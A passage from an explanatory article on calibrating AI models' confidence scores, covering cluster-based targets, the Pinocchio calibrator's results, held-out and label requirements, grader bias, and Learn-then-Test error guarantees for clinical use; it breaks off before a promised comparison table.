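One cluster consisted of three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an Imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. If the primary model got two of them right, the target for all three would be 0.67. Averaging the three labels makes the target less noisy. If the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, the target's standard deviation falls from 0.46 to 0.26.

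Averaging correctness over a cluster makes the target less specific to each answer. Suppose a cluster contains one question that the model gets right 95% of the time and two that it gets right half the time. The average target is 0.65 for all three, which is too low for the first and too high for the others. In a very large cluster, right and wrong answers would have the same target, and the calibrator could learn only how hard the topic is. Most of APRICOT's clusters contained three questions, so each answer's own label still made up a third of its target.

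Ulmer and colleagues compared both targets for two primary models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and questions about a passage of text (CoQA). Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

| Score | Vicuna, trivia | Vicuna, passages | GPT-3.5, trivia | GPT-3.5, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (%) | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.01 | 0.54 / 0.25 |
| Calibrator, individual labels | 0.81 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.65 / 0.14 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
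| Calibrator, cluster accuracy | 0.83 / 0.09 | 0.82 / 0.04 | 0.72 / 0.06 | 0.81 / 0.02 |

Training on cluster accuracy gave a lower ECE than training on individual labels in all four cases. It improved the ranking only on trivia, and the improvement was clear only for GPT-3.5. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the version with individual labels used a loss that gave right and wrong answers equal total weight. That weighting could account for much of the difference in ECE for GPT-3.5 on trivia, where 85% of answers were right. It can't do so for GPT-3.5's answers about passages, where 55% were right, because it would move a score by at most about 0.05 and the ECEs differ by 0.11.

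Given only the question, the calibrator predicted whether the model's answer would be correct with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.74. Adding the answer raised the AUROC by about 0.1 in three of the four cases. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.72, so the calibrator was in effect estimating how hard each question was.

Clustering also needs many questions and a good embedding model, and Ulmer recommends using individual labels when these aren't available. Mbacke and colleagues use the accuracy on similar questions as an input and keep the individual label as the target, so their calibrator can learn how much to rely on that accuracy.

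### Pinocchio and the shortage of errors

Pinocchio, which Hayes and colleagues released in September 2026, also predicts individual labels. The hardest part of building it was finding enough wrong answers from strong models. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors per 1,000 questions, too few for a calibrator to learn the many ways an answer can be wrong.

Hayes and colleagues dealt with this through their choice of questions and models. They favoured benchmarks, or standard test sets, on which strong models score between 20% and 80%, and left out easier ones such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Eleven of their 20 benchmarks include images, which strong models still misread fairly often. They used answers from four strong models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) and added answers from three less capable ones (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B).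 The training set contained 32,419 answers, 17,778 of them to questions with images.

Adding image questions to the training data also improved the calibrator's performance on text benchmarks. With 1,000 text answers, the image data raised AUROC from 0.730 to 0.789. With 2,500 text answers, the gain fell to 0.025.

Harder questions give the calibrator new examples to learn from, which duplicated errors do not, but they carry a related risk. Only about half the answers in Pinocchio's test set were right. A calibrator trained on questions that hard will score a clinic's answers too low if it cannot recognise that the clinic's questions are easier for the primary model.

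Pinocchio itself is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that accepts text and images. Its prompt contains the name of the benchmark, the name of the primary model, the question, the answer and any image. The prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, with "i" standing for no and "ii" for yes. The calibrator never writes an explanation. Hayes and colleagues take the raw scores, $z_{\mathrm{i}}$ and $z_{\mathrm{ii}}$, that it assigns to those two possible next tokens and convert them into a probability:

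$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{z_{\mathrm{ii}}}}{e^{z_{\mathrm{i}}} + e^{z_{\mathrm{ii}}}}.$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy on this one token, so the loss is the same as for a simple classifier. Reading the probability from the token works better than having the calibrator write it out as a number, which lowered its AUROC on a validation set from 0.859 to 0.749.

Training took two to three hours on four GPUs because the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. On text answers, a text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters did as well as the 8-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.861.

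### Good calibration with weak discrimination

Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio with other methods that need only one answer from the primary model. They tested the methods on 1,953 answers to questions that Pinocchio had not seen in training.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
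| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Stated confidence after isotonic regression has the lowest ECE, at less than one percentage point, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Always predicting the overall accuracy would give a Brier score of about 0.25. The recalibrated confidence lowers that by only 0.02, while Pinocchio lowers it by almost 0.09, even though its probabilities are off by 0.107 on average.

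Pinocchio's larger ECE is easier to fix than the weak ranking of stated confidence, which recalibration does not improve. The recalibrated methods had been fitted to labelled answers of the same kind as the test answers, but Pinocchio's scores had not. When the researchers applied Platt scaling to Pinocchio with 100 labelled answers per primary model, its average ECE fell from 0.103 to 0.064 and its AUROC stayed at 0.874 on that set of answers.

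The main result's breakdown by primary model covers only the three less capable models, with AUROCs of 0.886 for GPT-5-mini, 0.858 for GPT-5.2 and 0.835 for Qwen3.5. On separate held-out answers from the four stronger models, the AUROC was 0.856 and the ECE was 0.131. With Pinocchio's scores and an error limit of 5%, coverage was 14% for GPT-5-mini, 17% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Qwen3.5, so the user would still have to check about four answers in five.

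Part of the AUROC of 0.863 comes from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. The primary models were right on 17% of one benchmark's questions and 88% of another's, so a calibrator can rank many correct answers above incorrect ones by giving the harder benchmark lower scores. Within single benchmarks, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.793 and ranged from 0.557 to 0.958.

Hayes and colleagues pooled 1,006 answers from five science and general-knowledge benchmarks to illustrate how a telehealth service might use the scores, and obtained an AUROC of 0.898. On the main test set, the AUROC for each benchmark separately was lower, between 0.63 and 0.77. A clinic that asks one kind of question should expect results closer to the single-benchmark figures.

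### What Pinocchio uses to judge an answer

In a stricter test, Hayes and colleagues compared responses to the same question, using 397 questions that some primary models had answered correctly and others had not. A calibrator that didn't use the answer would rank the responses to each question no better than chance. Pinocchio ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.726 within each question. Its scores therefore depend on the answer as well as the question's difficulty. When the researchers paired answers with the name of a different model, the AUROC was still 0.705, so the scores don't depend only on the model's name.

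They also removed or shortened parts of the input:

| Input to the calibrator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full input | 0.863 |
| No model name | 0.850 |
| Answer cut to 400 characters | 0.836 |
| No benchmark name or model name | 0.813 |
| Blank question | 0.805 |
| Answer cut to 200 characters | 0.790 |

Most of the ranking ability remained when the question was blanked out, so the answer's text carries much of the information. Raising the usual 800-character limit to 1,600 increased the AUROC only to 0.869.

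Cautious language explains little of this. Removing hedges changed the AUROC of Pinocchio's ranking by less than 0.002, and inserting phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" lowered it by 0.019 in one set of the researchers' figures and by 0.006 in another. The inserted hedges also lowered the average score by 0.056, although the answers were no less correct. A change in a model's tone could therefore affect the scores' calibration more than their ranking.

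Some wrong answers show no sign of error in their text. Pinocchio gave 48 wrong answers, 2.5% of the test set, a score above 0.9. Many of them were fluent, plausible descriptions of an image that the primary model had misread. On benchmarks of professional reasoning, chemistry and graduate-level science, between 17% and 22% of wrong answers scored above 0.8. Pinocchio often made the opposite mistake on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the primary models answered correctly only about 17% of the time. At least half of the correct answers there scored below 0.2. Hayes and colleagues note that even correct answers to the hardest questions contain qualifications, which tend to accompany errors elsewhere.

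The fall from 0.863 to 0.813 without the two names matters most outside the laboratory. The model's name accounts for only 0.013 of the fall, and a clinic would often know it. The benchmark's name accounts for most of the rest, probably because it indicates the kind of question and how often models answer that kind correctly. A clinic can't supply a benchmark name, because questions about real patients don't come from benchmarks.

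## What held-out data a calibrator needs

A calibrator needs labelled cases that the primary model did not learn from. The model's training cases already have reference answers, but the model does unusually well on them. Suppose a diagnostic model is right on 99.5% of its 10,000 training scans and on 90% of new scans. A calibrator fitted to the training scans would have only 50 errors to learn from, and would give scores near 0.995 to outputs on new scans, which are right 90% of the time. Those 50 errors would also be unrepresentative. A network that can memorise most of its training cases tends to fail on the ones with wrong or ambiguous reference labels, while its errors on new scans come mostly from patterns it never learned.

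*A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (2023) explains the problem in terms of exchangeability, which means that swapping a new case with any old one wouldn't change the statistics. Training fits the outputs to the known answers, so outputs on training cases carry information about those answers that outputs on new cases lack. For example, the scores of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, tend to cluster around +1 and −1 on training data. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) reports that Platt therefore recommended fitting his curve to data kept out of training. The problem matters more the more the classifier overfits. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) describes using the same data for training and calibration without noticing any overfitting.

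One well-known confidence model was trained on the same data as its classifier. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues attached a small network to an image classifier's internal features and trained it to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. This probability varies even among correct answers, so the network could also learn from examples the classifier got right. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), tried a held-out set instead, and performance generally fell. The classifier was accurate and the held-out set was small, so the held-out set contained no more errors than the training set.

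An outside user can rarely choose held-out data known to be absent from the model's training data, because vendors keep that training data private. Public exam questions may be in it. Cases recorded after the model's release are safer, because the model cannot have learned from them.

### Four uses for labelled answers

The developer needs labelled answers to fit the calibrator, recalibrate its scores, choose a threshold for accepting answers, and test the result. Xiao and colleagues used 70% of each primary model's graded answers (about 10,000) for fitting, 5% (about 700) for recalibration and 25% (about 3,500) for testing. Using the same answers for two of these steps leaks information from one to the other.

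If the developer recalibrates on the answers used to fit the calibrator, its scores stay too extreme on new answers. A calibrator that has memorised some of its labels gives those answers scores near 0 or 1 and is nearly always right about them, so the recalibration map makes little correction.

Recalibrating on the test set makes the test meaningless. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) criticises much of the calibration literature for this practice, which it calls "train-on-test" calibration. The clearest case is isotonic regression, which replaces the scores in each group of neighbouring answers with the group's observed accuracy. Its ECE on the data it was fitted to is therefore zero, regardless of the number of answers.

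Choosing a threshold on the same data used to evaluate it is a less obvious form of leakage. If a threshold accepts 50 answers and its true accuracy is 90%, there is an 11% chance that at least 48 are right, which would make it appear to meet a 95% target. A developer who tries dozens of thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes is more likely to pick one that passed by luck. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) addresses this by dividing the answers into ten folds. It picks the lowest threshold that meets the accuracy target on nine folds, measures coverage on the tenth, and repeats this for each fold. If no threshold meets the target, that fold counts as zero coverage. This makes the coverage estimate less optimistic, but guaranteeing a limit on the error rate requires further statistical work.

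Choosing the calibrator's settings also requires held-out data. Xiao and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of answers processed between updates to the calibrator's parameters. Raising it from 1 to 16 cut the ECE from 0.146 to 0.025, but the calibrator's accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. A developer who picked the batch size by its ECE on the test answers would need other answers for an unbiased test.

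An independent test is also the only way to tell whether recalibration helped. When Xiao and colleagues recalibrated scores that were already accurate, Platt scaling raised the average ECE by 0.013 and isotonic regression by 0.005.

Cross-fitting lets a developer with few labels use each answer for both recalibration and testing. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) divides the answers into five folds, fits the map on four, applies it to the fifth, and rotates, so every answer is scored by a map fitted without it. This protects only the steps repeated in each rotation. If the developer chose the type of map by looking at all the answers, information from the test answers still leaks into the map.

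*A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* argues that its method needs no separate test set, because applying the rules of probability exactly amounts to splitting the data into training and test cases in every possible way. The argument assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. It does not apply to a map or threshold that a developer selected because it performed well.

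### Splitting by question, image or patient

Information still leaks between separate sets if they contain near-copies of the same case, such as different models' answers to one question. Hayes and colleagues therefore kept those answers together. Suppose a developer had seven answers per question and randomly assigned 15% of the individual answers to the test set. For any test answer, the chance that the other six answers to the same question were also in the test set would be $0.15^6$, or about 1 in 90,000. Almost every test question would therefore also appear in the training data, usually with several graded answers, and the calibrator might even match a wrong test answer to the same one in its training data.

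Medical data have the same problem because one patient may have several scans, and one scan may consist of dozens of nearly identical slices. If an old surgical clip makes the primary model report a bleed on one slice, it will probably do the same on the next. A calibrator trained on the first slice would look accurate when tested on the second, even if it had learned nothing about new patients. All the slices, scans and reports from a patient therefore belong in the same set.

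Repeated cases also make a dataset smaller than it looks. If each patient contributes $m$ slices, and errors on two slices from the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ slices estimate the accuracy about as precisely as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 slices from 50 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 95. Error bars that treat the slices as independent would be about three times too narrow.

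A split by patient estimates performance on new patients at the same hospital. A clinic that plans to use a calibrator built elsewhere needs a test on a hospital that contributed no data to the fitting. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* notes a similar limitation in its five folds, because items from the same source fall on both sides of every split, so it also holds out a whole set.

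### How many labels different tasks take

Training a calibrator from scratch takes far more labels than recalibrating an existing one.

| Task | Source | Labelled answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | Hayes and colleagues | 2,000 | 91% of full performance |
| Fine-tune a language model | Hayes and colleagues | 5,000 | 96% of full performance |
| Fine-tune a language model | Xiao and colleagues | About 10,000 per primary model | AUROC 0.857, ECE 0.017 for Llama-3.1-8B |
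| Fit a logistic regression to a few features | Pedapati and colleagues | 1,000 | AUROC 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Recalibrate for a new subject area | Hayes and colleagues | About 100 | ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 |
| Recalibrate for a new dataset | Xiao and colleagues | About 700 | ECE from 0.105 to 0.031 |

Calibrators need different amounts of held-out data because some have more to learn than others. Platt scaling fits two parameters to a single input, while a fine-tuned language model has to learn which features of a question and answer are associated with errors. *Binary Classifier Calibration* makes the same point about its own method, for which about 1,000 cases were enough.

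The accompanying learning curve suggests that the 91% and 96% are shares of the full AUROC, which is 0.896. If so, they overstate the gain from smaller datasets, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, or 56% of the full value. A calibrator achieves about 80% of the full improvement over chance with 2,000 answers and about 91% with 5,000.

Developers of small calibrators can borrow a sample-size calculation from clinical statistics. In an example from *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, the recommended minimum for a model with ten candidate parameters is 456 people, about 310 with the outcome and 146 without. The target is a calibration slope of 0.9. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low, as happens with overfitting.

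### Why the number of errors matters most

The total number of labels can be misleading, because strong models make few errors. To collect 100 errors, a clinic has to label about 500 answers if the primary model is right 80% of the time, 1,000 at 90%, 2,000 at 95% and 5,000 at 98%.

The number of wrong answers in the test set also limits how precisely a developer can measure discrimination. For a calibrator with a true AUROC of 0.8, whose scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a test on 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones estimates the AUROC with a standard error of about 0.032. Raising the number of right answers to 10,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.031, while adding 50 more wrong answers to the original test lowers it to 0.023.

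The budgets in the table come from tests where errors were common. About half the answers in Hayes and colleagues' test set were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about 50 errors. A clinic whose primary model is right 95% of the time would find about five errors in 100 answers, and would need to label about 1,000 answers to find 50. If about half the training answers were also wrong, 2,000 of them would contain about 1,000 errors, and the clinic would have to label about 20,000 answers to find as many.

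It is less clear that a shortage of errors explains weak results on easy questions. Hayes and colleagues report that the calibrator's AUROC was 0.724 on the benchmarks where the primary models did best, 0.909 on those of medium difficulty and 0.840 on the hardest. In a separate analysis, they found almost no correlation between the primary models' accuracy on a benchmark and the calibrator's AUROC on it. That analysis could have missed a relationship because AUROC was highest at medium difficulty, but the models may also make different kinds of error on the easy benchmarks.

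A clinic can find errors faster by labelling more of the answers with low scores. Choosing answers by their score does not bias a recalibration map, because the share of correct answers at each score stays the same. But to estimate the primary model's overall accuracy, the clinic has to weight each labelled answer by one divided by its chance of selection. Otherwise errors would be too common in the sample and the estimate would be too low.

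### Noise in a calibration check

A calibration plot compares the mean score in each bin with the share of answers that were right. If the true accuracy in a bin is $q$ and the bin holds $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the observed accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

For a bin of 50 answers with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the observed accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 50} = 0.042$, or about 4 percentage points. The observed accuracy will usually fall between 82% and 98%, so a bin with a mean score of 0.90 could look badly overconfident or underconfident by chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 answers in that bin.

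Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how this noise affects a whole calibration curve. They simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. The simulation made the model's probabilities exactly right, but at a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1.

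A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 people who have the outcome and 100 who don't, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 outcome events and ideally 200 or more. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that estimating calibration precisely often requires more than 200 people in each group. They also found that the number needed varies between models, depending on how widely the predictions spread.

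Riley and colleagues therefore calculate the sample size for each model. For the covid-19 model, estimating the AUROC with a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide requires 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. With 949 patients, the simulated curves still differed by 0.05 to 0.15 over most of their range. With 2,137, they differed by 0.05 to 0.10, and Riley and colleagues doubt that this improvement would justify the cost.

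The guidance is for models that predict disease, but the statistics are the same for any yes-or-no outcome. For a calibrator, the rarer outcome is usually an error, so collecting 200 errors from a primary model that is right 95% of the time requires labelling about 4,000 answers. A hundred labels may therefore be enough to fit a recalibration map but far too few to check it. Hayes and colleagues could measure the benefit of their 100 labels because they had many more labelled answers for testing.

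### When the labels are wrong

These calculations assume that the labels are correct, which is reasonable for questions with a definite answer. Hayes and colleagues audited 12,972 labels and found 18 doubtful ones. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to grade free-form answers, but gave it the reference answer. A summary of a patient's hospital stay has no single correct version, so the grader has to decide how serious each omission or mistake is.

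*Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) shows how much a calibrator's measured performance can depend on who labels the data. Its calibrator, ClinTrust, scores summaries that four open language models wrote from hospital records. It uses 26 features, including whether the numbers match the record and whether repeated summaries agree. Codex-GPT-5, a language model, labeled the summaries, and two physicians reviewed 200 summaries. ClinTrust had an AUROC of 0.846 (95% CI 0.788 to 0.896) against the language model's labels and 0.695 (0.619 to 0.768) against the physicians' labels, and the two intervals do not overlap.

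The graders differed greatly in strictness. Codex-GPT-5 called 93.4% of summaries problematic, the physicians 59.5%, and another language model, Phi-4, only 10.5%. Agreement between pairs of graders was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa between 0.009 and 0.151, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference in strictness explains much of this. If these percentages apply to the same summaries, the kappa between the two language models could not exceed 0.02 even if Codex-GPT-5 flagged every summary that Phi-4 did. Recalibration on physicians' labels only shifts the scores, so it can correct for strictness but cannot reverse the drop in AUROC. That drop suggests that Codex-GPT-5 and the physicians also disagreed about which summaries were worse.

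A short calculation shows which grading mistakes a calibrator can survive. Suppose that a share $q$ of some group of answers is right, and that the grader rejects a share $a$ of right answers and passes a share $b$ of wrong ones. A calibrator trained on the grader's labels learns the share that the grader passes,

$$\tilde q = (1-a)\,q + b\,(1-q) = b + (1-a-b)\,q.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all answers and sum to less than 1, $\tilde q$ rises with $q$. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$, true accuracies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become scores of 0.875, 0.575 and 0.275. The scores are in the right order but too close together, so a modest number of expert labels can correct them.

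Grading mistakes do more damage when they depend on the kind of answer. Suppose a grader favors fluent writing. Of 100 fluent answers, 60 are right, and the grader passes all 60 and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Of 100 terse answers, 80 are right, but the grader passes only 70 of those and none of the wrong ones. The calibrator learns to score fluent answers 0.9 and terse ones 0.7, when their true accuracies are 0.6 and 0.8. A test that uses the same grader would show perfect calibration, and more labels from that grader would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

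Automatic grading of clinical summaries has produced this kind of bias. *Faithfulness Metrics for Clinical Summarization* found that general-purpose measures of whether a summary is faithful to the record rely too heavily on how much text it copies. Copying is often a sign of faithfulness, but a summary can copy a diagnosis that doctors later ruled out. A calibrator trained on labels from these measures would learn to trust copied text.

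Training can improve automatic graders. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (2025) trained language models to check medical text against its source, using synthetic examples instead of physicians' labels. On 840 physician-annotated outputs from six tasks, training raised the models' agreement with the physicians, measured by an F1 score that combines missed errors and false alarms, from 66% to 83%. The best results were statistically no worse than a single expert's. A developer could use such a grader to produce the thousands of labels needed for fitting, and keep the physicians' labels for recalibration, setting thresholds and testing, where the grader's bias would otherwise go unnoticed.

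## Using labels to bound the error of accepted answers

If a clinic tries many thresholds on labelled answers and keeps the lowest one that meets its error limit, that threshold may have passed by luck. Its observed error rate is just under the limit, so the true rate can be above the limit if the sample happened to contain even slightly fewer errors than expected.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens. In simulations with 200 labelled cases and a 5% limit, the error rate at the chosen threshold exceeded the limit on new cases in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The new cases came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so these failures were due to chance alone.

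### How Learn-then-Test works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis that the labels have to rule out. The hypothesis is that the threshold's selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, is above the limit $\alpha$. The method has three steps:

1. Fix a list of $N$ candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each threshold $\tau_j$, count the labelled answers it accepts, $n_j$, and how many of them are wrong, $k_j$. Then compute the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$:
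$$v_j = \sum_{i=0}^{k_j} \binom{n_j}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n_j-i}.$$
3. Keep every threshold with $v_j \le \delta/N$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the clinic tolerates. The lowest of these accepts the most answers.

Many papers describe the second step as computing an upper bound on the selective risk. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the error rate at which $k_j$ or fewer errors would have probability exactly $\delta/N$. A threshold passes if this bound is at most $\alpha$, which is the same test.

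Suppose a threshold accepts 200 labelled answers, of which four are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of four or fewer errors would be 2.6%, so $v_j = 0.026$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold passes if it is the only candidate. If it is one of 100 candidates, $v_j$ has to be at most 0.0005, and the threshold fails.

Dividing $\delta$ by $N$ is the Bonferroni correction. Each unsafe threshold has at most a $\delta/N$ chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most $\delta$. The clinic can therefore choose any threshold that passes, even if it uses the same labels to choose.

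Testing in a fixed order avoids dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. The clinic starts at a high threshold and works down, testing each one at the full $\delta$ and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. But the highest thresholds accept too few answers to pass, so the clinic has to start at one that accepts enough.

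When no threshold passes, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports "not certified" and treats the error rate as undefined, not zero. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses the same kind of test to decide when a compressed language model can replace the full version. If no threshold passes, it sends every case to the full version.

### What the guarantee covers

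If $\hat\tau$ is the threshold that the method returns, the guarantee is

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\tau) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the random draw of the labelled cases. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, at most 5% of the samples a clinic might have drawn would produce a threshold with a true error rate above 5%.

The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be independent draws from the same population as the future ones. Many papers state this condition as exchangeability, which is slightly weaker. If the patients, the questions or the primary model change, the guarantee no longer holds. It also depends on the correctness labels, because wrong answers that the grader marks as correct are not counted as errors.

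The bound applies to the long-run error rate, so the error rate in a particular batch can exceed it. If the true rate is 4%, the next 100 accepted answers will contain more than five errors about one time in five.

Like calibration, the bound applies to an average over patients, so the error rate for a rare condition can be far above the limit. The guarantee doesn't give the probability that the answer for any single patient is right. More data would not remove this limitation entirely. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) study prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to contain the right one. They note that exact guarantees for a given individual are impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

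### How many labels a guarantee takes

The smallest possible certificate comes from a threshold that accepts $n$ labelled answers, all of them right. If the true error rate were $\alpha$, the chance of this would be $(1-\alpha)^n$. Setting that to at most $\delta$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\alpha)\bigr)}.$$

For $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the clinic needs 59 accepted answers with no errors. With 100 candidate thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, $\delta$ becomes 0.0005 and the clinic needs 149. The required number of answers grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, so testing 100 thresholds instead of one takes about 2.5 times as many answers.

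| Limit on the error rate | Error-free answers, one fixed threshold | Error-free answers, 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |

These minimums assume no errors among the accepted answers, and each error raises them. With one error, a 5% limit requires 93 accepted answers for a fixed threshold and 196 for 100 thresholds. Even a good threshold will often fail with the minimum number of answers. If its true error rate is 2%, the chance of finding no errors is 30% with 59 accepted answers and 5% with 149.

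The numbers also include only accepted answers. If a threshold accepts 30% of answers, the clinic has to label about 200 to get 59 above the threshold, or about 500 to get 149.

A looser bound can make certification impossible in practice. Zhou and Wang calculate that Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound, requires 1,520 error-free answers, while the exact binomial test requires 149. In their simulations with 200 labelled cases, Hoeffding's inequality certified nothing in eight of nine settings.

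Labels cannot make up for an inaccurate primary model. If the model is right on a share $a$ of cases and a clinic accepts a share $c$, the accuracy among accepted answers is at most $a/c$, even with a perfect ranking. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this limit as a first check. They tested eight small language models on ultra-rare diseases, and the best put the correct diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases. If a clinic accepted 10% of that model's diagnoses, at least 54% of the accepted ones would be wrong.

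### Guarantees on the average error

Conformal risk control is a related method that needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the expected loss on a new case, averaged over all the labelled samples that a clinic might have drawn. For a loss $L$ between 0 and 1, the method uses the least cautious setting $\lambda$ at which

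$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new case. With a 5% limit, 19 labelled cases with no loss are enough, because 1/20 is 0.05. But if many clinics used the method, only the average across clinics would meet the limit, and some would have an expected loss above 5%. A clinic that labels one sample and uses one threshold for a year will usually want the stronger guarantee of Learn-then-Test.

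Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of a tumour that a segmentation model misses meets this condition, because marking more of the image never increases it. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, fails the condition because a higher threshold can remove right answers and leave wrong ones. Suppose a threshold accepts 20 answers and one is wrong, an error rate of 5%. If a higher threshold removes ten of the right answers, the error rate rises to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

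A clinic could instead limit the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong, which never increases as the threshold rises. However, this is looser than applying the same limit to the error rate among accepted answers. At 20% coverage, a 2% limit on this share allows 10% of accepted answers to be wrong.

Researchers have tried to extend average guarantees to selective risk. *LEC* (2025) adds $1-\alpha$ for every accepted wrong answer, subtracts $\alpha$ for every accepted right one, and requires the expected total to be zero or less. In its experiments, error rates stayed below the limit $\alpha$. But *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which LEC's rule for choosing the threshold lets selective risk exceed $\alpha$, even with independent cases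 from one population.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds the possible excess in expected loss by how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is added or removed. Wang and colleagues note that an excess of $\beta$ becomes $\beta/r$ in the error rate among accepted answers, where $r$ is the coverage. At 10% coverage, an excess of 0.01 could add 10 percentage points to that error rate. Their own method starts from a threshold that separate labels have shown to be safe and lowers it only slightly. It often gains little when the safety margin is small. Learn-then-Test avoids the problem because it tests each threshold separately and doesn't require the risk to fall steadily.

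### A test on medical images

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) applied Learn-then-Test to five open vision-language models and three sets of medical questions. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from more than forty clinical tasks, and PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images. On average, the models answered 60.9% of the SLAKE questions correctly, but fewer than half of the others: 39.5% of the pathology questions and 47.2% of the multiple-choice ones. GPT-5-mini graded the answers against reference answers. It agreed with a non-expert annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers, but no clinician reviewed the labels.

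The researchers compared nine confidence estimators, which need different levels of access:

- **Internal states:** SAPLMA, InternalInspector, CCPS and BICR are probes, small networks that read the primary model's internal activations.
- **Token probabilities:** Two estimators average the log-likelihood or the entropy over the words of the answer. A third, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies.
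- **Further prompts:** Self-Probing asks the model to rate its answer from 0 to 100. Prompt Ensemble averages confidence over the question and ten paraphrases.

The researchers trained the four probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, so the training included no medical images. They used half of each medical dataset for calibration and the other half for testing. For each estimator, they tried 100 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and $\delta = 0.05$. Their bound was slightly looser than the exact one, so a 5% limit on the error rate of a single model's answers required at least 168 error-free answers, compared with 149 under the exact bound.

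The following table compares three ways of choosing a threshold for a single model, with an error limit of 20%. Each combination is one estimator, one model and one dataset.

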